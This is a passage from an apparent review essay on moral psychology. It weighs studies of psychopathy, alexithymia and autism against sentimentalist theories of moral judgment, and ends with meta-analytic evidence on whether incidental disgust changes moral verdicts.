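Only the link between psychopathy and weaker sensitivity to norms has held up consistently. The first two studies, of American online workers, found that people with more psychopathic traits were less sensitive to both consequences and norms and had a weaker preference for inaction. Later studies in China, Britain and the United States often failed to find the links with consequences or inaction, and a Polish study also found no link with consequences. *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, a preregistered study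 of 443 people, found that psychopathy reliably predicted only weaker sensitivity to norms. This link came from the affective and interpersonal traits, not from impulsivity or antisocial conduct.

*Do High Psychopaths Care More about Moral Consequences than Low Psychopaths* reports the same pattern among Chinese students. Those with more psychopathic traits gave slightly more utilitarian answers to ordinary dilemmas (a correlation of 0.12), but high and low scorers differed only in their sensitivity to norms. Process dissociation, another method of separating the two tendencies, gave a similar result. Psychopathic traits were unrelated to the tendency to choose the best outcome (−0.02) and were associated with a weaker tendency to reject harm (−0.15).

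*Effects of Primary and Secondary Psychopathy on Deontological and Utilitarian Response Tendencies* reports one partial exception. It distinguishes primary psychopathy, which is mainly callousness, from secondary psychopathy, which is mainly impulsive and antisocial behaviour. Undergraduates high in either kind were less concerned to avoid harm, and for secondary psychopathy this was partly because of alexithymia. Those high in secondary psychopathy were also more likely to choose the best outcome. So psychopathic traits may not always make people care less about consequences. It is safer to say that they don't generally make people care more.

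The CNI studies also count against Tassy's idea that psychopathic traits change choices but not judgments. People in general are less sensitive to norms when they say what they would do than when they say what is acceptable. But researchers have linked psychopathy to weak sensitivity to norms with both questions.

None of the 67 studies in Gawronski and Ng's review tested prisoners. The participants were mainly students, online workers and other volunteers, so we can't yet use the model to say how psychopathic offenders differ from other offenders. Psychopathic offenders may be extreme versions of Iris, or they may have learned to give the conventional answers well enough to score like Hugo.

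In studies using the model, people who feel more concern for others are more sensitive to norms, but not reliably more sensitive to consequences. In one experiment, Chinese students became more sensitive to norms after writing about something that had made them feel guilty, which suggests that guilt can change moral verdicts rather than just accompany them. Greene's theory predicts this. But it also predicts that careful thinkers will favour consequences over norms, and in the pooled studies people who reflected more were slightly more sensitive to both. A person who gives little weight to norms may therefore feel less emotion, reflect less, or both.

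## Alexithymia as the explanation of moral differences in autism, 2010 to 2025

Psychologists disagree about whether autistic adults answer sacrificial dilemmas differently from other people. One source of confusion is alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions. About half of autistic people have it. If alexithymia affects moral judgment, researchers who ignore it may attribute its effects to autism or miss a difference that autism did cause.

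### The Toronto scale

Researchers usually measure alexithymia with the Toronto Alexithymia Scale, on which people rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with 20 statements. Seven items are about identifying feelings, such as "I am often confused about what emotion I am feeling". Five are about describing them, such as "It is difficult for me to find the right words for my feelings". The other eight measure externally oriented thinking, a habit of attending to outside events rather than one's own experience. One of these is about preferring to analyse problems rather than just describe them, which has no obvious connection with emotion.

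Total scores run from 20 to 100. A score of 61 or more counts as alexithymia, and 52 to 60 as possible alexithymia. Someone who circled 3 for every item would score 60, one point below the cutoff for alexithymia.

Kinnaird, Stewart and Tchanturia (2019), in *Investigating alexithymia in autism*, pooled 15 studies of 366 autistic and 348 non-autistic people. In the nine studies that reported how many people scored high for alexithymia, 50% of autistic people did, compared with 5% of non-autistic people. *Alexithymia in Adult Autism Clinic Service-Users* gives higher estimates for the general population (12%) and for autistic adults at specialist clinics (56% to 66%).

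### The alexithymia hypothesis

In 2010 Geoffrey Bird and colleagues reported that people's brain responses to someone else's pain varied with how alexithymic they were, but not with whether they were autistic. In 2013 Bird and Richard Cook proposed more generally that the emotional differences people attribute to autism come from the alexithymia that often accompanies it. If so, autistic people without alexithymia should respond to other people's feelings much as non-autistic people do. Kinnaird and colleagues cite later research in which alexithymia, rather than autism, predicted trouble recognising emotions in faces, voices and music.

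A made-up example shows how the overlap can mislead. Suppose 50 of 100 autistic people have alexithymia, compared with 10 of 100 non-autistic people. Suppose also that, whether or not they are autistic, people with alexithymia approve of pushing the stranger off the footbridge 60% of the time, and people without it 20% of the time.

| Approve of pushing | Autistic people | Non-autistic people |
|---|---|---|
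| With alexithymia | 30 of 50 | 6 of 10 |
| Without alexithymia | 10 of 50 | 18 of 90 |
| Everyone | 40 of 100 | 24 of 100 |

In this sample, autism has no effect on how utilitarian people are, but a researcher who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that it makes them more utilitarian.

Some findings do not support the hypothesis. *No association between alexithymia and emotion recognition or theory of mind* reports that adolescents with more autistic traits had more difficulty recognising emotions, and that alexithymia did not account for this. The researchers relied on parents' reports, and parents may not know how well a teenager understands his own feelings.

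### Alexithymia and the footbridge

The hypothesis can explain moral differences only if alexithymia affects moral judgment. Indrajeet Patil and Giorgia Silani tested this in *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* (2014). They asked 331 Italian speakers online to rate how appropriate two sacrifices were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very): pushing the stranger off the footbridge and diverting deadly fumes towards a single patient.

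People with higher alexithymia scores found pushing the stranger more appropriate. Each extra point on the Toronto scale went with 2.5% higher odds of a higher rating, so a 20-point difference would go with about 64% higher odds. Patil and Silani had expected no such link in the fumes dilemma, where the harm is less personal. The link there fell just short of statistical significance, but it was about two-thirds as large (1.7% per point), so the study is weak evidence that alexithymia matters only for personal harm.

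Patil and Silani attributed the link to a lack of concern for the victim. Participants with more alexithymia reported less concern for other people in general, and those who reported less concern were more willing to push. However, lower concern explains very little of the result, accounting for a rise in approval of only about 0.03 points on the seven-point scale for each standard deviation increase in alexithymia.

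Brewer and colleagues cite another 2014 study by Patil and Silani, in which people with more alexithymia judged accidental harms more leniently. Alexithymia therefore can't explain why Moran's autistic adults judged accidents more harshly than other people. If some of those adults were alexithymic, their alexithymia probably made the difference smaller.

### Two studies of autistic adults

Gleichgerrcht and colleagues' *Selective impairment of cognitive empathy for moral judgment* (2013) found that 36% of autistic adults said they would push the stranger in the footbridge dilemma, compared with 14% of the comparison group. In the switch dilemma, the two groups chose to sacrifice one person at similar rates (78% and 72%). The autistic adults thought pushing was about as inappropriate as the others did, but they reported a weaker emotional reaction.

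The autistic adults who chose the sacrifice were also worse at working out what other people think and intend, so Gleichgerrcht and colleagues attributed their choice to poor cognitive empathy. But an autistic group usually includes many more alexithymic people than a comparison group, and the invented sample shows that this alone could produce such a difference. The researchers also used only one dilemma of each kind, so the result may depend on something peculiar to the footbridge dilemma.

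Patil and other colleagues then tested 15 autistic and 16 other adults in Vienna with six personal dilemmas. This time the autistic adults were slightly less willing to make the sacrifice, though not reliably so. Seven of them were alexithymic, compared with none in the other group. Their alexithymia should have made them more willing, so something else must have reduced their willingness.

Among the Vienna team's autistic participants, those with more alexithymia reported less concern for others and accepted more sacrifices. Those with stronger autistic traits reported more personal distress at other people's suffering and accepted fewer sacrifices. The team attributed the second pattern to this distress and concluded that the two influences had cancelled out.

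In the invented sample, two large, opposing effects could also cancel out and leave a normal average. Suppose that autism itself lowers approval by 16 percentage points. Then 22 of the 50 alexithymic autistic people would approve of pushing, and so would 2 of the other 50 autistic people. That makes 24 out of 100, the same as in the non-autistic group.

Whether it did so in Vienna is much less certain. The team fitted a model of several connected traits to data from 15 people, and such models are unstable in small samples. The link between alexithymia and lower concern was only marginally significant. Among the 331 Italians in the earlier study, personal distress did not predict answers to the footbridge dilemma.

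Recent work also complicates the idea that distress comes from autism and coldness from alexithymia. *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed questionnaires from 713 Chinese students. Students who had trouble identifying their feelings reported more personal distress, but hardly any less concern for others (a correlation of −0.02). Lower concern went mainly with externally oriented thinking, though that correlation was also weak (−0.15). So if alexithymic people do care less about the man on the bridge, the reason may not be that they can't tell what they are feeling. However, the students weren't asked for moral judgments, and they reported no history of mental illness.

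### The same verdicts by another route

Brewer and colleagues dealt with the overlap by comparing 25 autistic adults with 22 other adults who had similar alexithymia scores. Everyone read 100 statements, such as "I could easily hurt you" and "I bought you a present", and rated how acceptable it would be to say each one to someone. They then reread the statements and chose the emotion each one made them feel. The researchers combined the acceptability ratings into a score that was higher for people who accepted more nasty statements and fewer nice ones.

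| | Autistic adults | Other adults |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1.79 | 1.92 |
| Correlation of score with alexithymia | −0.05 | 0.72 |
| Correlation of score with naming unusual emotions | 0.09 | 0.74 |

The autistic and non-autistic adults' average scores did not differ reliably. But alexithymia was associated with much less typical moral judgments among the non-autistic adults, and not among the autistic adults. Brewer and colleagues suggest that non-autistic people consult their feelings about a statement, while autistic people may rely on social rules they have learned.

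Alexithymia can be compared to a cold that takes away a cook's sense of taste. Suppose two cooks make equally good soup, but one salts it by tasting and the other by measuring. On an ordinary day, you couldn't tell from the soups who does which. If both cooks catch the cold, only the first cook's soup will get worse.

The result matters more for the claim that emotions help to produce moral verdicts than a simple difference between the groups would. If autistic adults had given odd verdicts, the cause could have been emotion, poor understanding of other people or a different upbringing. But if emotions help to produce verdicts, the verdicts should change when something interferes with the emotions. This apparently happened in the non-autistic group. It didn't happen in the autistic group, whose verdicts were still normal on average. If Brewer and colleagues are right, emotions help to produce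 verdicts in most people, but people can also reach ordinary verdicts without relying on emotion.

Alexithymia scores varied less in the autistic group, which would weaken correlations there, but by the usual correction a correlation of 0.72 would fall only to about 0.55. Careless answering is harder to rule out. Someone who answers at random will score around 60 on the Toronto scale, name odd emotions and rate both threats and presents near the middle. A few such people among the 22 non-autistic adults could produce both of the high correlations. Careless answering could also explain why the more alexithymic of these adults found it less acceptable to tell someone "I bought you a present", which trouble with emotions does not readily explain.

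The statements are also mild, and some, such as "I never wash my hands", concern manners more than morality. In the Vienna study, where the question was whether to kill someone, alexithymia did predict the autistic adults' answers. Perhaps a learned rule is enough to decide whether to threaten a friend but not whether to push a stranger to his death.

Other researchers have found signs that autistic people reach moral judgments in a different way. Rajerison, Desnavailles and colleagues (2025), in *Dual process in moral decision making in autistic adults without intellectual disability*, gave six dilemmas to 30 autistic and 31 non-autistic adults, who answered immediately and again after 20 seconds of thought. The groups mostly made the same decisions, except in their immediate answers about whether Heinz should steal the drug. But they gave different justifications in four dilemmas, including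 the footbridge. *Autistic people differ from non-autistic people subjectively, but not objectively* describes an experiment with short stories about a child's character, what the child did and how it turned out. When deciding which of two children was better or worse, autistic young people relied more consistently on what the children did, while non-autistic young people tended to consider character as well.

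Autistic people's feelings do seem to affect their morality. *Moral foundations in autistic people and people with systemizing minds* reports that autistic people had about as much affective empathy as others. Those with more of it put more weight on protecting people from harm (a correlation of 0.29, compared with 0.39 in non-autistic people). Their skill at working out what others feel was not reliably related to this concern. But the questionnaire measured general values, and someone whose feelings make him care about suffering can still judge a particular remark by a rule.

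### Alexithymia and callousness

Alexithymia might also predict utilitarian answers only because alexithymic people tend to have psychopathic traits. In *How psychopathy connects alexithymia to decisions that sacrifice others*, the journalist Eric Dolan (2025) describes Serra Şandor's study of 238 Turkish university students. Students with more alexithymia were more willing to sacrifice others in personal dilemmas, but not in impersonal ones. Their scores for callousness, or primary psychopathy, fully accounted for the link.

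"Accounted for" is a statistical term here. The students filled in all the questionnaires in the same period, so the results can't show that alexithymia made anyone callous. Callous people may just pay less attention to feelings, including their own. The two questionnaires may also partly measure the same thing, since shallow emotion is central to psychopathy.

Şandor then showed emotional pictures to 49 of the students, chosen for high or low alexithymia. The high-alexithymia group had weaker skin responses and reported weaker reactions. Psychopathic traits also predicted moral answers less well in this group than in the low-alexithymia group. Dolan takes this to mean that low arousal itself shapes the alexithymic students' decisions. But Şandor measured arousal while the students looked at pictures, not while they considered the dilemmas.

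The CNI model shows more clearly what these groups have in common. Highly alexithymic people, like people high in psychopathy, are less sensitive to norms but about as sensitive to consequences as everyone else. Autistic traits seem to work differently. *Empathy, Trait Autism and Alexithymia, and Moral-Dilemma Judgments* (Ng, Ong and Gawronski, 2024), a study of 964 people, found that these traits were associated with giving more weight to consequences but not with less concern for norms.

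*Beyond Trolleyology* points out that researchers have usually blamed poor empathy for the utilitarian answers of all three groups. If Ng and colleagues are right, an alexithymic man might push the stranger because he gives less weight to the rule against killing, and an autistic man because he gives more weight to saving the five lives. Alexithymia would then explain at most part of how autistic people answer dilemmas. The result is hard to reconcile with the Vienna study, in which people with stronger autistic traits chose to sacrifice someone less often, but Ng and colleagues had a far larger sample.

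### Having an emotion without identifying it

All of this research measures alexithymia with questionnaires that ask people about their feelings, which people with alexithymia have trouble reporting. Kinnaird and colleagues acknowledge that this is strange, but they cite an experiment in which the questionnaires agreed fairly well with a more objective test. Researchers compared how aroused people said they were with their skin conductance. People with higher alexithymia scores showed a weaker match between the two, and also weaker skin responses.

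*The Impact of a Novel Mimicry Task for Increasing Emotion Recognition* distinguishes type 1 alexithymia, in which people react less emotionally, from type 2, in which they react normally but can't interpret or describe the reaction. The Toronto scale does not directly measure how strongly people feel, so two people with different types could get the same high score.

Suppose Felix has type 2 alexithymia. When he imagines pushing the stranger, his stomach tightens, and he thinks he must be hungry. If he still says that pushing would be wrong, a rationalist can't cite him as someone who judges without emotion, because he has the emotion. His judgment is also compatible with the constitutive claim, which doesn't require people to be able to name the emotions they feel.

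On Damasio's theory, a bodily reaction can hold someone back without his noticing it, so Felix should hesitate to approve of pushing, like anyone else. If he doesn't, then having the reaction isn't enough to hold him back, and he would also have to recognise it as dread of what he is about to do. Researchers could test this by recording alexithymic people's skin responses while they consider the dilemmas, as Moretto and colleagues did with vmPFC patients, and comparing the verdicts of those who react strongly with the verdicts of those who hardly react.

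## Whether psychopathy and autism are opposite failures of empathy, 1996 to 2025

Arguments from psychopathy assume that psychopaths don't respond emotionally to other people's distress. On the standard picture, they lack affective but not cognitive empathy, and autistic people show the reverse. If both claims are true, psychopathy and autism form a double dissociation. Philosophers could then treat psychopaths as people who lack one emotional response but understand others perfectly well.

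According to *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions*, Cleckley already thought that psychopaths understand emotional information but can't use it to guide what they do. Blair (2005), in *Responding to the emotions of others*, added the comparison with autism and argued that the two conditions doubly dissociate.

### Blair's evidence

For *Theory of Mind in the Psychopath* (1996), Blair and colleagues gave 25 psychopaths and 25 other inmates an advanced test of mind-reading by the psychologist Francesca Happé. The two groups did equally well. The psychopaths also did better than the most able autistic adults Happé had tested, though this compares results from separate studies.

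By 2005 Blair could list four studies of mind-reading in psychopaths. Three found no impairment, and the fourth relied on a rating scale that researchers don't normally use to measure mind-reading.

The evidence on affective empathy came mainly from bodily responses, which are useful here because they don't depend on what a manipulative person chooses to say about himself. Blair's own research had found that psychopaths react weakly to sad faces. Two studies from the 1970s found that they also responded weakly to signals that another person was about to suffer, though an earlier study had not found this.

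Blair was more cautious about autism. He thought the evidence that autistic people lack affective empathy was weak, but this does not show that they have it. For instance, autistic children usually recognise emotional expressions as well as other children of the same verbal ability, although they often seem bad at it.

### A direct comparison

Jones, Happé and colleagues (2010), in *Feeling, caring, knowing*, were the first to give both groups the same tests. They compared 21 boys with psychopathic tendencies, 21 autistic boys, 23 boys with conduct problems but few callous traits, and 31 boys from ordinary schools. All were aged 9 to 16.

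The boys said how much fear or guilt they would feel in various situations, such as after making a quiet girl cry. They also took a false belief test and described short films in which two triangles seem to trick or coax each other.

| | Psychopathic tendencies | Autistic | Ordinary schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear they would feel (1 to 4) | 2.3 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Guilt they would feel (1 to 4) | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
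| False belief test (out of 14) | 14.0 | 13.2 | 13.9 |
| Seeing intentions in the triangles (out of 20) | 12.3 | 11.2 | 13.8 |

In another task, the boys imagined hurting someone to get something they wanted. Those with psychopathic tendencies cared less about the victim's feelings than boys from ordinary schools, and said they would feel less bad about it than the autistic boys did. Boys with conduct problems but no callous traits answered much like the boys from ordinary schools, so bad behaviour alone doesn't seem to explain the difference.

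The design was fair to the autistic boys because the questions told them what the other person felt. A boy who wouldn't have noticed his friend's sadness could still say how much it would bother him.

The results cross over as a double dissociation requires. The boys with psychopathic tendencies did better than the autistic boys on the false belief test, and the autistic boys reported more fear and more regret. But nearly everyone got almost full marks on the false belief test, so it could hardly have revealed a mild weakness in the psychopathic group. On the triangle films, which were harder, the boys with psychopathic tendencies scored between the other two groups and did not differ reliably from either. The difference in guilt was also unreliable. The boys rated their own fear, and a boy who is hard to frighten might still feel sorry for someone else.

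Calling the two conditions opposites is misleading, since one person can have both. *Autism spectrum disorder and psychopathy* (2006) measured psychopathic traits in 28 autistic boys chosen for their difficult and aggressive behaviour. According to Jones and colleagues, the boys with both conditions had trouble with both kinds of empathy, while the others had trouble only with taking another person's perspective.

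### Do psychopaths read minds normally?

Song, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, pooled 42 studies with 7,463 participants. People with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse at working out what others think or feel (a correlation of −0.126). The correlation was similar for tasks about thoughts and intentions (−0.146) and tasks about feelings (−0.118).

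Song and colleagues calculate that a study needs about 388 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation this small, and the typical study had about a 22% chance. Blair's 1996 study of 50 men would have had roughly the same chance as the typical study, so its null result is what we should expect whether psychopaths read minds normally or slightly badly.

Psychopathy accounts for less than 2% of the variation in these scores, so the old view that psychopaths read minds normally is nearly right. For Finlay's suggestion that most psychopaths don't understand their victims' fear to hold, the deficit would have to be much larger. However, most participants were not offenders. In samples from prisons and psychiatric institutions, the correlation was −0.107, with a margin of error from −0.24 to just above zero.

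Two members of Song's team, Gillespie and Abu-Akel (2025), have since found the reverse. In *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors*, they showed 92 healthy adults a film about four friends having dinner and asked what the characters were thinking and feeling. People who scored higher on meanness made fewer mistakes, and in particular were less likely to read too much into what they saw. But the participants, mostly young women, averaged 44 on a meanness scale that runs to 57. That average is surprisingly high for healthy volunteers, so the result needs repeating before anyone weighs it against 42 other studies.

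The claim about autism also has problems. Damian Milton's double empathy problem casts doubt on tests that ask autistic people to infer the mental states of non-autistic people, and alexithymia may explain some of the low affective empathy that researchers have attributed to autism.

### Do psychopaths lack affective empathy?

The most sceptical answer comes from a 2025 review by the philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and three colleagues, which Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster* summarises. The review covered 66 studies of 5,711 people assessed with Hare's checklists. Only 182 of the studies' 1,672 results about empathy (10.89%) were statistically significant. Larsen and colleagues concluded that there is little evidence that people with high scores on the checklists lack empathy.

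Counting significant results doesn't show how large a difference is, or even whether there is one. If researchers run 100 tests, and psychopathy makes no difference to what 80 of them measure, about four of those 80 will be significant by chance. If the other 20 measure something psychopaths are worse at, but the studies are so small that they detect it only 35% of the time, about seven more will be significant, for a total of 11 out of 100. The review's figure is therefore compatible with a real deficit in one kind of empathy.

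Chance alone would make about 84 of the 1,672 results significant, less than half the number the review found. The excess could come from a real deficit, but it could also arise if researchers tried several analyses and reported the ones that worked, which Larsen and colleagues suspect happened. Their best evidence is that 18.6% of the results were significant in studies with low statistical power, compared with 10.7% in studies with high power. A real deficit should have appeared more often in the high-powered studies, which are better able to detect it.

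Even so, the 10.89% combines very different tests. In some, people named the emotion in a photograph of a face. A man who feels nothing for the person in the picture can still correctly label the face "sad", which adds a null result to the count. To make arguments about moral judgment, we need the results for affective empathy alone.

Larsen and colleagues had a good reason for not averaging the results. More than a third of the studies gave incomplete statistics, and researchers had left out more than a fifth of the results. Any average would have relied on guesses for about half the data.

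Other teams did calculate averages, and they found a deficit. Campos, Pasion and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy*, combined 477 reports covering 142,692 people, with these differences from comparison groups, in standard deviations:

| | Affective empathy | Cognitive empathy |
|---|---|---|
| People high in psychopathy | −0.40 | −0.22 |
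| Antisocial groups | −0.11 | −0.43 |

This is a milder version of the standard picture, since people high in psychopathy have less cognitive and affective empathy, but the larger gap is in affective empathy. In antisocial people generally, the larger gap is in cognitive empathy. A study that mixes callous men with men who have long criminal records but aren't callous could therefore easily miss the callous men's greater lack of affective empathy.

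Campos and colleagues found the strongest relationship between affective empathy and callous traits (correlations of −0.34 to −0.46). *Cold hearts and dark minds* reports a similar figure for psychopathy as a whole, −0.347 across 11 studies. But where both measures are questionnaires, some of the correlation arises because they ask about similar things. Someone who says on one form that other people's troubles don't bother him will probably say on the next that he feels little sympathy.

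A large prison study partly avoids this problem, because interviewers rated the men's psychopathy. Radecki, Maurer and colleagues (2023), in *Cortical structure in relation to empathy and psychopathy in 800 incarcerated men*, compared 178 prisoners who scored at least 30 on the PCL-R with 289 who scored 20 or less. The high scorers reported feeling less concern for others and taking other people's perspectives less often. After the researchers adjusted for the overlap between these two measures, only the difference in concern remained.

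The men described their own empathy, and a rater scoring them for callousness may rely on much the same description. But if manipulative men exaggerate how much they care, that would hide a difference rather than create one. This study is good evidence that psychopathic prisoners feel less concern on average, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that their empathy is normal.

The dispute isn't settled. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* (2026) repeats the usual contrast between autism and psychopathy, then cites Larsen's review as evidence that the pattern is inconsistent. Part of the disagreement is about what the evidence is used for. Larsen and colleagues mainly asked whether a court should infer from a man's checklist score that he lacks empathy. A difference of 0.40 standard deviations is far too small to support that inference. If empathy scores follow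 a bell curve, about a third of high scorers would have more affective empathy than the average person in the comparison group.

### Brain scans

Patients with vmPFC damage have weak social emotions, so several theories proposed that the vmPFC or nearby areas also work badly in psychopaths. *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 brain-scan studies of this part of the brain. Of 1,573 tests, 85.4% found no significant relationship with psychopathy. The significant results were scattered across the region, although a specific fault should have produced a cluster.

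Three of the researchers, including Larsen, also worked on the 2025 empathy review, and this one has the same weakness of counting significant results. But here the larger studies point the other way. In the largest third of studies, 18.3% of tests of vmPFC activity were significant, compared with 6.4% in the smallest third, as we would expect if there is a real but small effect. Reduced activity in people with high total scores was also more common in empathy tasks, where 37.5% of studies found it at least once, than across all tasks (13.3%).

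Deming and colleagues have therefore shown that psychopathy should not be treated as a version of vmPFC damage, but not that the vmPFC works normally in psychopaths. Blair had already rejected the comparison with vmPFC damage in 2005 because the two groups behave differently. Patients with this damage may lash out when threatened or frustrated, but unlike psychopaths, they aren't more likely to hurt people to get something.

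In *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem*, Larsen argues that brain scans have made the diagnosis of psychopathy look better founded than it is. This may be true, but weak evidence from scans doesn't show that psychopaths feel what other people feel. Scanners measure blood flow, and two men with similar activity in the vmPFC could still react very differently to someone crying.

### If the emotion isn't reliably missing

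Nichols's second premise was that psychopaths lack normal emotional responses to other people's suffering. The evidence supports the weaker premise that they have less affective empathy on average. Prinz's argument depends on guilt and anger, which most of this research doesn't measure.

Whether psychopaths have less affective empathy or none matters to both rationalists and sentimentalists. Aharoni's offenders sorted moral from conventional wrongs about equally well whatever their total psychopathy score. Many of the high scorers may have had enough feeling for victims to learn the distinction in the ordinary way, so the rationalist can't assume they managed it without emotion. The ten psychopaths in Blair's first study, who condemned everything, don't help the sentimentalist either. If some of them had normal affective empathy, something else, such as impatience with the questions, may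 have caused their mistakes.

Larsen also argues that there is little evidence that psychopaths lack moral judgment. If he is right about both empathy and judgment, psychopaths have both, like most people, and studying them can't show whether judgment depends on empathy. But his argument about judgment relies on the analysis by Marshall and colleagues, which included few offenders.

Total checklist scores are therefore a poor way to find people who lack the emotion. Clinicians also struggle to score lack of remorse and empathy reliably, according to studies that Larsen and colleagues cite.

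Researchers could instead choose people by their emotional responses. They might show 200 prisoners films of people in distress, record their skin conductance and ask what they felt. They could then pick the 20 who responded least, even when encouraged to imagine the victim's pain, and match them with 20 who responded normally and had similar intelligence, impulsivity and criminal records. If the unresponsive prisoners judged unfamiliar cases as well as the others, that would be real evidence for the rationalist. If they did worse, the sentimentalist could attribute this to their missing emotion with much more confidence than Blair's studies allow.

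## What the dissociations show about each sentimentalist claim, 2009 to 2026

Researchers have not found anyone in the four groups who clearly has no moral emotion. They have mostly studied people who seem to have less of it than usual, or who lost some of it as adults. These cases test some versions of sentimentalism much better than others.

### The constitutive claim

The evidence is strongest against the version of sentimentalism that requires a feeling at the time of judging. Patients with vmPFC damage condemn successful poisonings as strongly as healthy people do, although their social emotions are weak. Nobody measured what they felt as they answered, so they may have felt enough to meet the requirement. Few sentimentalists want to defend this version. Prinz doesn't, because he accepts that people often express moral beliefs without feeling anything at the time.

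As Larsen (2020) explains in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*, Prinz thinks a moral belief is an emotional disposition in long-term memory. If Elsa says murder is wrong but would feel no disapproval on seeing one, on Prinz's theory she never really believed it. A patient could in principle refute this theory by sincerely judging murder wrong while having no tendency to feel guilt or anger about it in any circumstances.

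That would be hard to show, because what someone feels at one moment is a poor guide to their moral views. Larsen describes a person who is furious when another driver makes an illegal left turn in rush hour but later calms down. If a feeling can be stronger than the belief behind it, it can also be weaker. Researchers would have to look for guilt and anger in many situations, which they haven't done with any patient. The vmPFC patients turn down unfair offers more often than other people, so they presumably still have some disposition to get angry.

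Prinz also has a thought experiment about a woman called Mary, who grows up alone without any moral feelings. She reads the classics of moral philosophy and learns that some philosophers tell us to maximise pleasure and others tell us to act on principles that everyone could follow. Prinz thinks she still has no moral beliefs of her own, and will have none until the thought of killing someone disturbs her. But a rationalist can reply that if Kant's arguments convinced Mary, she now believes that killing is wrong. The thought experiment will convince only people who already share Prinz's intuition. Evidence from a real person like Mary would be more useful, and psychopaths were supposed to be the closest real cases.

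Defenders of the constitutive claim can also say that psychopaths only borrow moral words from other people. Evidence from a patient could refute this only if they said in advance what would show that he was judging for himself, such as condemning a painful ritual that he thinks most people approve of. The defence also fits EVR poorly, because he had moral convictions of his own for decades.

### Judging that anger would be fitting

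Neo-sentimentalists tie moral judgment to emotion without requiring the judge to feel it. They hold that judging an act wrong is judging that guilt would be a fitting response for the person who did it, and anger for others. May attributes a view of this kind to the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson.

A comedy writer's own joke no longer amuses her after she has heard it two hundred times, but she can still judge that it is funny, meaning that amusement is the right response to it. In the same way, an exhausted aid worker who has no anger left can still judge that a massacre was wrong.

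"Fitting" can't just mean "useful". A hostage has a good reason not to get angry with his kidnapper, who might shoot him, but anger would still fit what the kidnapper did. Neo-sentimentalists also can't explain fittingness just by saying that anger is fitting whenever an act is wrong, because then they would be using wrongness to explain wrongness.

Judging without feeling is consistent with this view. A patient would refute it only by judging acts wrong without having any idea of guilt or anger, or while denying that either would ever be fitting. None of the studies of the four groups looked for such a patient.

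The clinical cases could still matter indirectly, depending on whether someone who has never felt guilt can understand what it would be for guilt to be fitting. If they can, they can make moral judgments without feeling anything, which is most of what a rationalist wants. If they can't, neo-sentimentalism includes a developmental claim, and people with lifelong deficits are evidence about it. The evidence from patients therefore threatens neo-sentimentalism less than any other version of the constitutive claim, but also gives it very little support.

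### The causal claim

Huebner and colleagues think that moral judgments come from our "causal-intentional psychology", the capacities we use to work out who caused what and what they meant to do. Emotion often comes after the judgment. As Strohminger points out, an emotion could then motivate what people do next without having influenced the judgment.

May gives a similar account in more detail. People tend to think that killing an enemy is worse than letting him die, and that poisoning a colleague's coffee on purpose is much worse than doing it by mistake. They reach these verdicts quickly and often can't explain them. They can also hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule, and nobody concludes from this that judgments of grammar depend on emotion. People also make moral distinctions in stories about damaged property, and May doubts that these stories are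 upsetting enough for emotion to explain the answers.

This is good evidence that people can reach many verdicts by fast, unconscious reasoning. But the vmPFC patients were more willing to approve high-conflict sacrifices, which suggests that emotion sometimes contributes too.

May has two replies. The first is that the patients' answers are unusual only in a narrow range of cases, so emotion matters at most for condemning certain harms that serve a greater good. This is correct, since the patients' other verdicts are mostly normal. The second reply is that blunted emotion may just make patients pay less attention to morally relevant facts.

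If dread normally makes people notice the man they are about to push, as the reply about attention suggests, then dread helps to produce the verdict, and the causal claim requires nothing more. May denies only that a bare feeling influences verdicts independently of reasoning. Researchers could test his explanation by reminding vmPFC patients of facts they may have overlooked, for example that the man is frightened and that they would be using his body to stop the trolley. If the patients' answers became normal, May would probably be right about how the emotion works. If their answers didn't change, they would seem to be missing something other than information.

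### Adding disgust to healthy people

Experimenters can induce an emotion in healthy people, though they can't remove one. They have mostly used disgust because, unlike anger, it doesn't presuppose that anyone did anything wrong. If an angry participant judges a thief harshly, the cause could be the anger or the thought that the theft was unjustified. A bad smell in the room can make a participant feel disgusted without making them think that anyone did something wrong.

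In experiments on incidental disgust, people sat at a filthy desk, drank something bitter or watched a revolting film clip, then made moral judgments about unrelated stories. Landy and Goodwin (2015) pooled 51 such studies, with 5,102 participants, in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* They call any theory on which feelings cause moral judgments "neo-sentimentalist", so they are testing that causal claim and not the view that to judge an act wrong is to judge that anger at it is fitting.

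| Studies | Average effect of disgust, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All 50 studies of moral verdicts | 0.11 |
| Published (31) | 0.17 |
| Unpublished (19) | 0.03 |
| Published, after correction for missing studies | −0.01 |
| Judgments of acts that aren't moral matters (13) | 0.21 |

An effect size of 0.11 is tiny. If people's ratings of an act on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 points, disgust would make the average rating about two points harsher. Landy and Goodwin calculate that disgust explains 0.3% of the variation in moral judgments.

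Even this effect may be a product of publication bias. If journals published every small study, about as many results should fall below the average as above it, but most of the small published studies fell above. When Landy and Goodwin used a method that adds the studies that seem to be missing, ten in this case, the effect vanished. The method gives only a guess at what went unpublished, but the unpublished studies they obtained support the same conclusion.

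The last row covers the stronger causal claim, that a feeling can make a neutral act seem wrong. Its average is larger, which is surprising because Avramova and Inbar found very little evidence for this claim. But only 13 studies tested it, and the seven unpublished ones showed no reliable effect.

May notes that disgust rarely changes anyone's mind about whether an act is wrong. In the hypnosis experiment that Prinz relied on, disgusted participants rated the wrongness of an act of bribery at 91 out of 100 and the others rated it at 79, so both groups condemned it. Prinz and a colleague also used irritating noise to make people angry. This sometimes moved the average verdict from about the middle of the scale to slightly beyond it, but these studies all came from one laboratory.

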